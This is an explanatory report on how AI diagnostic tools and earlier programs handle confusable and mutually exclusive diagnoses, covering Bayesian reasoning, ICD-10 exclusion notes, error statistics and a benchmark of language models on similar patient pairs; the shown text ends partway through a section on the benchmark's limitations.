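# Safety risks of AI clinical decision support in differential diagnosis: similar diseases, mutually exclusive subtypes and the origins of error

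## What is a differential diagnosis, and how do diagnostic errors happen?

A differential diagnosis is a list of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms, signs and test results. Clinicians use further questions and tests to narrow the list, and they reach many diagnoses this way, even when they never write the list down or say it aloud.

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or suggestions for a decision. Its newest form is the large language model, a program trained on a lot of text to predict how a passage continues. It can turn a typed case summary into a differential within seconds. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (Barish, Auerbach and Ranji, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 12% of physicians reported using AI as a diagnostic tool, and says the share has probably grown since. Doctors made many diagnostic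 errors before these tools existed, and much of the vocabulary for the tools' errors comes from research on doctors.

### One patient, from complaint to diagnosis

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 62-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after four days of fever and cough. She had a knee replaced three weeks ago. Her temperature is 39.4°C, she is short of breath with an oxygen saturation of 91%, and it hurts when she breathes in.

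The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a US expert committee, describes what happens next as a loop in which clinicians gather information, interpret it and form a working diagnosis, repeating these steps until they judge that they know enough. Here the doctor's working diagnosis lists bacterial pneumonia, influenza, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung), and perhaps a lung tumour with an infection behind it. These are confusable diseases, meaning that their findings overlap so much that only a few features separate them. Breathlessness can occur in all four, so it does little to distinguish them. The doctor needs discriminating findings, which are symptoms, signs or test results that are much more likely with one of these diseases than with another.

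By Bayes' rule, the odds of one disease against another after a finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of how often the finding occurs in each disease. Suppose the doctor thinks pneumonia is six times as likely as embolism, and the chest X-ray then shows no infiltrate, the white patch that pneumonia usually leaves. If, for illustration, 10% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of patients with embolism have such an X-ray, the odds drop from 6:1 to 1:1 (6 × 0.10 ÷ 0.60 = 1). A finding equally common in both diseases has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

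Next, a nasal swab comes back positive for influenza. Influenza explains the woman's fever and cough better than it explains her low oxygen with a clear chest X-ray. It would be easy to stop at influenza, but the doctor examines her legs and finds that one calf is swollen. A CT scan then shows clots in both lungs, so the final diagnosis is both influenza and pulmonary embolism.

Closure is the point at which clinicians stop searching for a diagnosis. The National Academies committee described a step just before closure, called verification, in which clinicians check whether the leading diagnosis explains the findings and fits the patient's risks, and whether a single diagnosis is enough. Treatment can start before closure. For a disease like embolism, where delay can kill, the committee accepted a low threshold for testing and treating while the diagnosis is still uncertain.

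*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient in a Swiss hospital who had a history of extensive vein clots and whose doctors had paused a blood thinner before a procedure. Three days later the patient had sharp pain on breathing in, then fever and a rising need for oxygen. The doctors suspected pneumonia, but the X-ray showed no infiltrate, and they chose to watch and wait. The findings that distinguished pulmonary embolism from pneumonia had been in the chart for hours when the patient fainted later that day and a CT scan found emboli in both lungs.

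### Rival explanations and diseases held at the same time

A list of disease names can be a differential, in which the diseases are possibilities (A or B), or a set of concurrent diagnoses, which the patient is said to have at the same time (A and B). The two may look identical in writing.

Type 1 and type 2 diabetes are mutually exclusive diagnoses, which are diagnoses that cannot both be true of one patient at one time, by definition or by biology. In type 1 the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin; in type 2 the body responds poorly to insulin and the supply gradually falls short. If a thin man of 35 has high blood sugar, "type 1 or type 2 diabetes" is a good differential, and antibody tests can help to settle it. But a record that lists both types as conditions he has contains an error, whichever type he turns out to have.

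When candidate diagnoses exclude one another, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so evidence for type 1 is also evidence against type 2. Influenza and embolism can occur together, so their probabilities can add up to more than 1. For the woman in the emergency department, both are close to 1 after her scan.

A wrong entry in a differential is therefore not an error in itself. The National Academies committee similarly wrote that a working diagnosis may be imprecise or incomplete without being a diagnostic error. A wrong entry in a list of concurrent diagnoses is an error, and hospital patients often have many diagnoses to get wrong. In *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025) tested models on 1,000 hospital admissions with a total of 14,403 diagnostic codes, an average of more than 14 each (a few of the codes,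 such as homelessness, were not diseases). One prompt told the model to give only confirmed main diagnoses and to list the three most likely alternatives under each. Another asked for both "as many potential diagnoses as possible" and conditions already diagnosed. If a model answers a request like the second with a single list, the clinician has to work out which entries are guesses.

### How a language model makes the list

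Older decision support systems used knowledge that people had written down. Rule-based programs stored rules such as "if these findings, consider this disease". Probabilistic programs stored figures for how common each disease is and how often it produces each finding, and used them in the calculation shown above. A language model has neither these rules nor these figures. It splits the case description into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the list is finished. The probability of a whole diagnosis *d* after a case description *c* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: P(*d* | *c*) = P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × …. This is the probability that certain words come next in a text, and training on medical writing ties it only loosely to the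 probability that the patient has the disease. Nothing in the procedure prevents the model from listing two incompatible diagnoses. The reasoning models that Barish and colleagues recommend for complex differentials write out intermediate steps first, but they also generate those steps token by token.

In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) took 392 published cases and the differentials that three models (GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2) had produced for them in 2023. They then used a separate model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score how predictable each diagnosis was given the case text. Correct diagnoses tended to be more predictable. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis scored as more predictable than a randomly chosen wrong one about two times in three. Within a single list, the correct diagnosis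 was more predictable than the average wrong one in roughly nine lists out of ten, but it was not reliably more predictable than the highest-scoring wrong one, which is where one would expect to find a confusable disease. The scoring model is tiny by current standards, so these figures do not indicate how accurate today's models are, but they do show that a phrase can fit a case description very well and still be the wrong diagnosis.

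### How common errors were before AI

A diagnostic error is a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis, or a failure to explain the diagnosis to the patient. This definition follows a National Academies committee and depends on the outcome for the patient, whether or not anyone made a mistake. In 2015 the committee reported a conservative estimate that 5% of US adults who seek outpatient care experience such an error each year. Post-mortem research linked diagnostic errors to about 10% of deaths, and reviews of medical records attributed 6 to 17% of adverse events in hospitals to them. The committee did not think the evidence was good enough to estimate a national total.

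In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimated that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 people a year, 371,000 of whom die. Their plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000. They started with 15 dangerous diseases (five vascular, five infectious, five cancers), took the number of new cases a year from hospital discharge data and cancer registries, and multiplied it by published rates of missed diagnosis and of serious harm. For example, there are 1.47 million cases of pneumonia a year. Doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 9.5% of them, or about 140,000, and misdiagnosis causes death or permanent disability in 4.6% of all cases, or about 68,000. Adding the remaining vascular events, infections and cancers brought the total to 603,000. These three groups account for 75.8% of serious harm from misdiagnosis in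 clinical studies, so the team divided by 0.758 to cover all diseases.

Miss rates differ widely between diseases, including those on the feverish woman's list. Newman-Toker and colleagues give rates of 9.5% for pneumonia, 20.4% for clots in the veins and lungs, and 22.5% for lung cancer. They give 1.5% for heart attacks, which hospitals have worked for years to catch with better blood tests and chest-pain protocols.

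Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) raised serious objections to the total in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* Every harm figure in the calculation depends on the estimate that 30.8% of errors end in serious harm, which comes from 374 harmed patients in five studies. Two of those studies asked physicians to recall errors, and physicians are presumably more likely to recall the bad ones. Two more selected records by warning signs that over-represent patients who came to harm. The fifth relied on voluntary reports and probably underestimated the proportion. They also doubted that missing a secondary condition does as much damage as missing the main one, so they preferred the estimate that counts only main diagnoses, which is 549,000. They wanted it to say that errors "contributed to" the harm, because some of these patients would have died even with the right diagnosis.

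Newman-Toker (2025), in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, raises the estimate of serious harm in the United States to about 909,000 cases a year, relying on a new study by Dalal and colleagues. They reviewed 675 admissions to the general medicine service of a Boston teaching hospital and found harmful errors in 7.2% of inpatients and severely harmful ones in 1.1%. Applied to all US admissions, the severe-harm rate gives 376,000 inpatients a year, 2.8 times what Newman-Toker's team had previously estimated for hospitals. Newman-Toker concedes that people admitted for planned surgery may have a lower risk than medical inpatients, but argues that chart review misses many errors. Nobody can yet quantify either effect. Half a million a year seems a defensible minimum for serious harm in the United States, and the true figure could be much higher.

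Counts of all errors, harmful or not, are much less certain because researchers disagree about what to count. Marx and colleagues found an error in 52 of 347 Swiss medical inpatients (15%), about double the Boston rate, but they included errors that did no harm. Five of their patients (1.4%) suffered major harm, which is close to the Boston figure for severe harm, but with so few patients the similarity may be chance. For emergency departments, a US government agency has suggested that 7.4 million patients a year may be misdiagnosed. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* objects that this figure is extrapolated from four small studies, none of them American.

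The 2023 estimate counts only diseases that patients had and doctors missed or found late. It leaves out diagnoses of diseases the patient does not have, which Newman-Toker acknowledges most studies ignore or badly undercount. For this report, that gap matters more than the dispute over totals, because the estimates would include few errors such as a chart that lists both type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

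### Where the errors come from

Eighteen years before he co-wrote the sceptical editorial, Mark Graber and his colleagues studied the causes of 100 diagnostic errors involving internists in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005). They found the errors through autopsy discrepancies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, then examined the records and, where they could, interviewed the clinicians. Ninety of the errors had injured the patient, and 33 of the patients had died. In seven cases the researchers found no person or system at fault, as can happen when a disease presents atypically or a patient gives misleading information. In the other 93 they counted 548 contributing factors, nearly six per case. System faults, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65% of the cases and faults in thinking to 74%, so many cases had both.

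The most common single cause was premature closure, accepting a diagnosis before checking reasonable alternatives. Lack of knowledge was uncommon. The errors were not a random sample, and the reviewers knew how each case turned out, which makes the correct diagnosis look more obvious than it was. Still, the Swiss reviewers found a similar pattern two decades later. In 40 of their 52 patients with an error, the doctors had considered the correct diagnosis late or never.

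If doctors miss diagnoses mostly because they fail to think of diseases they know, an AI tool that lists possible diagnoses addresses the right problem. Barish and colleagues chose a single case to illustrate this, that of a woman on chemotherapy whose doctors had blamed her failing lungs on pneumonia and heart failure. A language model suggested damage from the chemotherapy drug, which nobody had considered, and she improved quickly on a steroid.

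Several other habits of thought cause the same kind of failure. Anchoring means holding on to the first hypothesis despite later evidence. In another of the Swiss cases, doctors treated a red, swollen, blistered leg as erysipelas, a skin infection, and also worried about a clot. When the patient's blood pressure fell overnight, they attributed this to a pulmonary embolism. By morning the patient was in emergency surgery for necrotizing fasciitis, a tissue-destroying infection that had been in the leg all along. The reviewers recorded that the doctors had given too much weight to a competing diagnosis, a problem they found in half of the patients with errors.

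Satisfaction of search means missing a second diagnosis because the doctor stopped looking after finding the first. It differs from premature closure in that the first diagnosis may be correct. If the doctor had sent the woman with the knee replacement home after her positive swab, the diagnosis of influenza would have been right, but the doctor would have missed the embolism, which might have killed her.

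Automation bias means following a machine's suggestion when one's own evidence should have overruled it. The same doctor would show this bias if they typed the fever, cough and swab result into a language model, saw influenza at the top of its list, and canceled the CT scan despite having felt the swollen calf.

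## When can two diagnoses not both be true?

Anyone who knows the definitions can tell, without examining the patient, that a chart listing both type 1 and type 2 diabetes is wrong. When doctors, medical coders and programmers say that two diagnoses "cannot go together", they sometimes mean that a patient cannot have both conditions, and sometimes only that record-keeping conventions don't allow both to be listed.

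### Kinds of incompatibility

Some pairs of diagnoses exclude each other by definition. People with inherited haemophilia A are born with a faulty gene for clotting factor VIII, while those with acquired haemophilia A are born with a working gene and later make antibodies against the factor. Both groups bleed and have low levels of the factor, but nobody can have both diagnoses, because the gene is either faulty or working at birth. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes also exclude each other, because their names refer to different causes of one disease.

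Other pairs are contradictory states of a single disease. A leukaemia cannot be in remission and in relapse on the same day, but it can move from one to the other within a month. Both chart entries were then true when written, so a checker needs the dates. A patient can have chronic kidney disease and an acute kidney injury at the same time, even though "chronic" and "acute" sound like opposites.

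A diagnostic rule can also prevent two diagnoses from both being true. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, allows a diagnosis of major depressive disorder only if the patient has never had a manic or hypomanic episode, not counting episodes caused by a drug or a physical illness. If a woman with three past depressive episodes becomes manic, her diagnosis changes to bipolar disorder, and the earlier episodes count as part of it.

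Sometimes one diagnosis already includes another. In disseminated intravascular coagulation, clotting throughout the body uses up the platelets. ACDIS's *Note from the Instructors*, a summary of 2026 coding advice for hospital documentation staff, calls it an error to add a separate code for low platelets in these patients, unless the doctor has documented an independent cause. The patient does have low platelets, so both diagnoses are true and the second code is merely redundant.

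Finally, a diagnosis can fail to fit the patient's age or sex. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a program with about 6,500 stored relations between findings. One was that a patient with infrequent periods must be female. But the sex recorded in a chart is an unreliable guide to anatomy. A transgender man registered as male can be pregnant, and a transgender woman can have prostate cancer. A rule based on which organs the patient has would be safer. Firm age limits are also rare. Some inherited forms of Alzheimer's disease start as early as 35, though a diagnosis at that age could be mistaken for a data entry error.

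### Impossible pairs and unlikely ones

A patient cannot have two mutually exclusive diagnoses at once, but can have two that are unlikely to occur together. If two unrelated diseases each affect one person in 1,000, one person in a million will have both by chance, or roughly 340 people in the United States.

The distinction between rare and impossible pairs of diagnoses matters because findings multiply the odds, so evidence can raise a small probability but not a probability of zero. If a programmer marks a rare pair as impossible, the program will never suggest it, however clear the test results are.

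Patient counts do not reliably distinguish impossible pairs of diseases from rare ones. In a database of 10,000 people, the expected number with both of the diseases above is 0.01, so finding no such patient does not show that the diseases exclude each other. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *CLIMB*, where they built artificial patients with up to four diseases each. They measured how strongly two diseases A and B go together with the ratio P(A and B) ÷ [P(A) × P(B)], which equals 1 when the diseases coincide as often as chance predicts. For one of their two data sources, they calculated it from the confirmed diagnoses of real children. A language model proposed impossible pairs and clinicians verified them, instead of the team using the ratio to identify them. The team also rejected combinations of diseases whose age ranges did not overlap or whose findings contradicted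 each other.

This is a reasonable way to build test cases, where wrongly excluding a pair of diagnoses only makes the test a little narrower, but in a clinic the same mistake could lead clinicians to miss a disease.

### How medicine writes exclusion down

An exclusion rule is a written rule that forbids a diagnosis, or a pair of diagnoses, under stated conditions. The largest collection in everyday American use is in ICD-10-CM, the classification that hospitals and clinics use to turn diagnoses into codes. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), which federal law requires coders to follow, defines two kinds of note:

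- An Excludes1 note means that coders should never use the two codes together. It is for conditions that "cannot occur together", such as the congenital and acquired forms of one condition.
- An Excludes2 note means that the excluded condition is not part of the one above it, but a patient may have both, and coders may then record both.

The codes for type 1 diabetes (E10) and type 2 diabetes (E11) each have an Excludes1 note listing the other. HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM reference*, a commercial copy of the edition in force since October 1, 2026, shows type 2 among the exclusions under E10. A similar copy from RapidClaims shows type 1 in the notes under E11.

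AAPC's *ICD-10-CM Code for Type 1 diabetes mellitus E10* gives the full E10 list, and the rest of its entries are more mixed. Drug-induced diabetes and diabetes after removal of the pancreas are rival causes, like type 2. The list also includes unspecified high blood sugar, which practically every patient with untreated type 1 diabetes has. This entry prevents coders from recording the same problem twice, as with the low platelets above, and cannot mean that the two never occur together. An Excludes1 note is therefore good evidence that two codes do not belong on one claim, but weaker evidence that a patient cannot have both conditions.

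The guidelines allow both codes in an Excludes1 pair when the two conditions are unrelated. Their example is F45.8, a catch-all code for certain physical complaints with psychological causes, including teeth grinding and painful periods. It has an Excludes1 note for G47.63, sleep-related teeth grinding. A patient who only grinds her teeth should get one of the two codes. If she has psychogenic period pain and also grinds her teeth at night, both codes are correct. When it is unclear whether the conditions are related, the coder has to ask the clinician. A program that enforces Excludes1 as a list of banned pairs would reject the correct record of a patient with both conditions. The exception does not allow both types of diabetes to be recorded together, because they are forms of one disease.

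The notes also change without any change in the diseases. According to Allzone's *ICD-10 Excludes1 vs Excludes2 Updates for 2026*, an update effective April 1, 2026 converted Excludes1 notes to Excludes2 in areas including tumours, blood and immune disorders and respiratory failure. Software that checks exclusion rules, such as the coding system in Yu (2025), *Hybrid-Code v2*, therefore needs the edition that applied on the date of the visit.

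DSM-5 puts its exclusions in the criteria for each disorder. Some, like the exclusion for past mania, depend on the patient's history. Many others require that another mental disorder does not explain the symptoms better, or that the symptoms do not come from a drug or a physical illness. A coder can look up an Excludes1 pair in a table, but deciding what explains a symptom better takes clinical judgement. Psychiatrists have also revised these rules. DSM-IV did not allow a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in a child with autism, but DSM-5 has allowed it since 2013. A model trained on older psychiatric writing may have learned the old rule.

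### Patients who fit both descriptions

A patient can have both asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), although the two are easily confused and often appear as alternatives in a differential. Airway narrowing typically varies and reverses in asthma but persists in COPD, usually after years of smoking. A woman who has had asthma since childhood and has smoked for forty years can have both diseases. If a program treats the two as mutually exclusive and keeps only COPD, she may get a long-acting bronchodilator without an inhaled steroid, which is a standard treatment for COPD but dangerous in asthma.

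Diabetes is a harder case. Suppose a man with type 1 gains a lot of weight in middle age and his body starts to respond poorly to insulin, as in type 2. The code list puts diabetes "due to autoimmune process" under E10, while AAPC's *ICD-10-CM Code for Type 2 diabetes mellitus E11* shows "insulin resistant diabetes" under E11. He fits both descriptions and has both disease processes, but the notes forbid using the two codes together. The ban makes sense only if each label names the main cause of the diabetes. His record should then give type 1 as the diagnosis and insulin resistance as a further finding, which keeps the information that affects his treatment.

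Allowing diseases to coexist also means that the findings of two diseases can together match the description of a third. *A Computational Analysis of Diagnostic Misrecognition in Co-Occurring Primary Headache Disorders* applied logic to the formal criteria for headaches and found 72 potentially spurious diagnoses of this kind. For example, if a patient has both exercise headache and cluster headache, the combined symptoms may satisfy the criteria for SUNCT, a rare disorder of brief one-sided attacks with a red, watering eye. The extra diagnosis breaks no exclusion rule, so a clinician could detect that it is spurious only by asking which findings occur in the same attack.

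### Occam's razor and Hickam's dictum

Medical students learn to look for one disease that explains all of a patient's findings, a principle doctors call Occam's razor. The standard reply is Hickam's dictum, which Aberegg, Poole and Locke (2024), in *Hickam's Dictum*, quote as "a patient can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases". However, a patient cannot have two diseases that are mutually exclusive. When diseases can occur together, how many to expect is a question of probability.

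Autzen (2022), in *Diagnostic Parsimony*, discusses a patient who seems to have bacterial pneumonia but is also coughing up small amounts of blood. Pneumonia alone can cause this, but it is unusual. Alternatively, the patient could have both pneumonia and an airway tumour. A well-known textbook argument favours the single disease because the probability of two unrelated events both occurring is the product of their probabilities, which is smaller than either.

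Autzen objects that this argument favours the single diagnosis for every patient. The probability of pneumonia and a tumour can never exceed the probability of pneumonia, whether the patient is a healthy teenager or a 70-year-old smoker, because "pneumonia" includes the patients who also have a tumour. But a doctor who diagnoses pneumonia usually means pneumonia and no tumour. Whether that is more likely than pneumonia with a tumour depends on the patient.

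Suppose, as an invented example, that the symptoms are five times as likely with both pneumonia and a tumour as with pneumonia alone. If one in 10,000 young patients with pneumonia has a tumour, the symptoms raise the odds of a tumour to about 1:2,000, and Occam's razor correctly favours pneumonia alone. If one in 20 elderly smokers with pneumonia has a tumour, the symptoms raise the odds from 1:19 to 5:19, a probability of 21%.

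Pneumonia alone is still the more probable diagnosis for the smoker, at 79%, but that does not determine what to do. Autzen cites a standard threshold for treating a possible disease, T = 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treatment if the disease is present and *H* is the net harm if it is absent. Applied loosely to a CT scan with a benefit nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, and the smoker should have the scan.

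MDedge's *As Populations Age, Occam's Razor Loses Its Diagnostic Edge* describes research by Aberegg and his co-authors that bears on how often patients have several unrelated diseases at once. They sorted multiple diagnoses into four groups: a silent condition found by accident, a disease already known, a disease causally linked to the main one, and an independent disease with its own symptoms. In the articles they reviewed, 40% of multiple diagnoses had a causal link and almost a third involved a disease already known. Of 265 physicians they surveyed, 79% thought an independent disease was the least likely of the four. The team also read 220 published case records and found a unifying diagnosis in every one.

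That last result needs caution because journals choose puzzles with satisfying solutions, and a "unifying" diagnosis here can be a causal chain of several diseases. Ordinary patients, especially old ones, are less likely to fit a single diagnosis. Kesmen and colleagues cite research showing that more than half of people aged 65 and over have two or more conditions. MDedge also reports that older patients with a chronic illness were 30 to 60% less likely than similar patients without it to receive treatment for an unrelated second disease, as one would expect if doctors attribute new symptoms to the old disease.

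A patient can have several diseases at once by coincidence. *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis* describes an emergency patient who was vomiting blood and had chest pain and difficulty breathing. A tear in the oesophagus would have explained all three symptoms, but the patient had a collapsed lung, acute pancreatitis and bleeding in the upper gut.

### One patient, three scores

A diagnostic program needs a decision structure that allows some diseases to coexist and prevents it from diagnosing others together. If it simply asserts every disease that scores at least 0.5, it will diagnose all three diseases in a patient who scores 0.5 for type 1 diabetes, 0.5 for type 2 and 0.6 for hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid).

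| Structure | Type 1 | Type 2 | Hypothyroidism | What the program asserts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate yes/no decisions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | All three, an impossible set |
| One choice among three diseases | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | Nothing |
| One choice within diabetes, a separate decision on the thyroid | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Hypothyroidism, and diabetes of undecided type |

Dividing each score by the total, 1.6, gives the second row, which sums to one. This treats hypothyroidism and diabetes as mutually exclusive, so a patient with good evidence for both is diagnosed with neither.

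Changing the threshold does not help, because the two types of diabetes have equal scores and any threshold accepts both or rejects both. With separate decisions and a threshold of 0.55, the program asserts hypothyroidism and rejects both types of diabetes. With a single choice and a threshold of 0.3, it again asserts all three diagnoses.

In the last row, the two types are alternatives whose probabilities add up to 1. The program can therefore be certain that the patient has diabetes while giving each type a probability of 0.5. If it instead decides on each type separately and treats them as independent, it loses this information and gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the patient having both types and another 0.25 to the patient having neither. For a real patient, the choice would also need options for rarer types and for no diabetes.

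The thyroid diagnosis should be a separate decision, but it can still be evidence about the type of diabetes. Type 1 diabetes and the most common kind of hypothyroidism are both autoimmune, and they tend to occur in the same people. If, for illustration, autoimmune hypothyroidism were three times as common in people with type 1 as in people with type 2, confirming it would change the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 in favour of type 1. Antibody tests for diabetes would then be the obvious next step.

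The code list has no separate code for diabetes whose type is not yet known. AAPC lists "diabetes NOS" (not otherwise specified) under E11, the code for type 2, so a coder who reads "diabetes, type not yet known" files it as type 2. If tests then show type 1, the chart will contain both codes even though no doctors disagreed.

### How early programs handled it

Programmers had tried versions of all three structures long before language models. In Leeds in 1971, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues tested a program for sudden abdominal pain. As the commentary *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* explains, it used Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities of seven diseases. For findings *s*, the probability of disease *Dᵢ* was

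P(*Dᵢ* | *s*) = P(*s* | *Dᵢ*) P(*Dᵢ*) ÷ Σⱼ P(*s* | *Dⱼ*) P(*Dⱼ*).

The sum in the denominator runs over all seven diseases, which forces their probabilities to add up to one. The program therefore treated every patient as having exactly one of them. This worked well for this complaint, as the program's top diagnosis was right in 91.8% of 304 patients, against 79.6% for the most senior clinician on each case. But eight patients had other conditions that needed urgent surgery, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a ruptured spleen, which the program could not diagnose. It also could not diagnose two diseases in one patient, such as an inflamed gallbladder and pancreatitis, which gallstones can cause together.

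INTERNIST-1, which a University of Pittsburgh team began in the 1970s, covered more than 500 diseases, so it could not assume that each patient had only one. It gave each disease points for the findings it explained and subtracted up to 40 points for each finding it left unexplained. It then identified which diseases competed with the leading one. According to Miller and colleagues, two diseases are competitors if the findings that one leaves unexplained are a subset of those that the other leaves unexplained. Otherwise they may coexist.

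The feverish woman with the new knee can serve as an example. Take four of her findings (high fever, cough, low oxygen and a swollen calf) and a simplified description of each disease:

- Influenza leaves the low oxygen and the calf unexplained.
- Pneumonia leaves only the calf unexplained.
- Embolism leaves only the high fever unexplained.

The findings that pneumonia doesn't explain are a subset of those that influenza doesn't explain, so the two diagnoses compete. When embolism is compared with either of them, neither set of unexplained findings contains the other, so embolism may coexist with influenza or with pneumonia.

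However, the rule is based only on which findings a disease explains, not on biology. It treats influenza and bacterial pneumonia as competitors, although pneumonia is a common complication of influenza. It can also allow two diagnoses that should exclude each other. If a patient has the antibodies of type 1 diabetes and the dark skin patches that often accompany insulin resistance, the rule allows both type 1 and type 2 because each leaves one finding unexplained. INTERNIST-1 settled one group of competitors at a time and gave bonus points to diseases linked to those it had already diagnosed, which helped with complications but did not prevent impossible pairs. On 19 difficult published cases, it did about as well as the hospital's clinicians and worse than the experts who discussed the cases. Miller and colleagues did not consider it reliable enough for clinical use.

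*Probabilistic diagnosis using a reformulation of the INTERNIST 1 QMR knowledge base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) turned this knowledge into a probability model, QMR-DT. Each disease became a separate yes/no variable, so any number could be present at once. Each disease that is present has its own chance *qᵢ* of causing a given finding. If nothing else can cause the finding, it is absent only when all of these diseases fail to cause it, which has probability (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)….

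In such a model, once one disease accounts for a finding, the probability of the others falls but does not reach zero. Suppose that 1% of patients have type 1 diabetes and 10% have type 2, and that each type causes high blood sugar with probability 0.9. After a high reading, the model assigns about 91% to type 2 alone, 8% to type 1 alone and 1% to both, although the probability of both should be zero.

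*A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* describes a later network, from the company Babylon, that also used mostly yes/no variables and added a layer of risk factors above the diseases. To make two diagnoses mutually exclusive in such a network, its builders have to add a constraint or replace the two variables with one whose values are type 1, type 2 and neither.

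## Why do language models mix up diseases that share symptoms?

Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B, and 90% of people with this complaint have A, so the odds of A to B are 9:1. If fever is equally common in both diseases, a fever leaves the odds at 9:1, and so does any other symptom that is equally common in both. Then a test gives a result that is 20 times as likely in B as in A. The odds become 9:20, and the probability of B rises from 10% to 69% (20 ÷ 29). A language model that overlooks this result stays at 90% for A, and its answer looks well supported because every shared symptom fits A.

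Besides overlooking a finding, a model can get the probabilities wrong by ignoring how common each disease is or by counting related findings twice. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a scoring scheme for models' written answers, also covers these two errors. A model that ignores A's 90% starting probability and begins from even odds gives B a 95% chance. A model that counts the test result twice, for example once as a number and once as the doctor's comment on it, gives B 98%. Both models name the likelier disease, but A still has a 31% chance, and a doctor who trusts the higher figures for B may skip the test that would have found A.

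Some symptoms help distinguish two diseases only when considered together. Suppose half of patients with disease A have a rash and half have joint pain, and the same is true of disease B. In A the two symptoms occur independently, so a quarter of patients have both. In B they always occur together, so half of patients have both. Neither symptom by itself favours B, but having both doubles the odds of B relative to A.

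These calculations all assume that a patient has either A or B, so they do not cover a patient who has both when the model names only one.

### Similar patients, different diagnoses

In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether models detect what separates two similar patients. They took 448 measurements from each patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, including vital signs, blood tests and severity scores, from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. For each of 200 diseases, they trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to separate patients with the disease from those without it. They kept the 20 measurements most important for this classification and defined the distance between two patients as the average difference across those 20, each scaled from 0 to 1.

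They then paired a patient who had the disease with one who did not. The two had to be closer together than three-quarters of the pairs in which both patients had the disease, and the team kept the closest matches. The models were given all 448 measurements for one patient at a time and answered yes or no to whether that patient had the disease. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered yes for the patient with the disease and no for the other. Coin flips would get 25% of pairs right.

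GPT-4o judged 68% of these patients correctly but got both patients right in only 37% of the pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the figures were 58% and 20%. Flipping a coin for each patient would get 25% of the pairs right on average. Exactly one patient in each pair has the disease, so a model that gives both the same answer gets one patient right but the pair wrong. The last two columns of the table follow from this.

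| Model | Patients correct | Pairs correct | Same answer for both | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 37% | 62% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 30% | 64% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 31% | 52% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 20% | 75% | 4% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Llama scores below a coin flip because it gave the two patients different answers in only a quarter of the pairs. When its answers differed, they were right about five times in six, and GPT-4o's were right nearly every time. So these two models' errors came mostly from giving both patients the same answer, and rarely from swapping the two diagnoses. The last two columns are estimates because the published scores are not fully consistent. For one model, GLM-4.7, the single-patient score is slightly higher than its pair score should allow.

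The models also tended to answer "no". In a second set of pairs, both patients had the disease but looked very different, and GPT-4o recognised it in both only 30% of the time. This is partly due to the cut-off for "yes". Each answer came with a confidence between 0 and 1, and when the researchers lowered the cut-off from 0.5 to between 0.43 and 0.48, the share of sick patients that GPT-4o recognised rose from 52% to 65%. A lower cut-off also causes more false alarms.

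Yu and colleagues then sorted 128,904 wrong answers into four types, using the explanations that the models wrote:

- **Combinatorial neglect (34.0%).** The model mentions individual clues but does not put them together, as with the rash and joint pain above.
- **Feature misweighting (23.1%).** It gives a finding too much or too little weight.
- **Comorbidity conflation (22.7%).** It mixes up the disease in question with the patient's other conditions. Gemini, for example, diagnosed a sleep disorder in a 78-year-old with sepsis and dementia, largely because intensive care disturbs sleep.
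- **Biomarker omission (20.3%).** It refers to a key test result in the explanation and disregards it in the answer.

Combinatorial neglect made up nearly half of the errors of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, while the weakest models more often left out basic test results.

### Problems with the test

The thirteen models are old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.7, date from late 2025, and neither did better than GPT-4o on the pairs.

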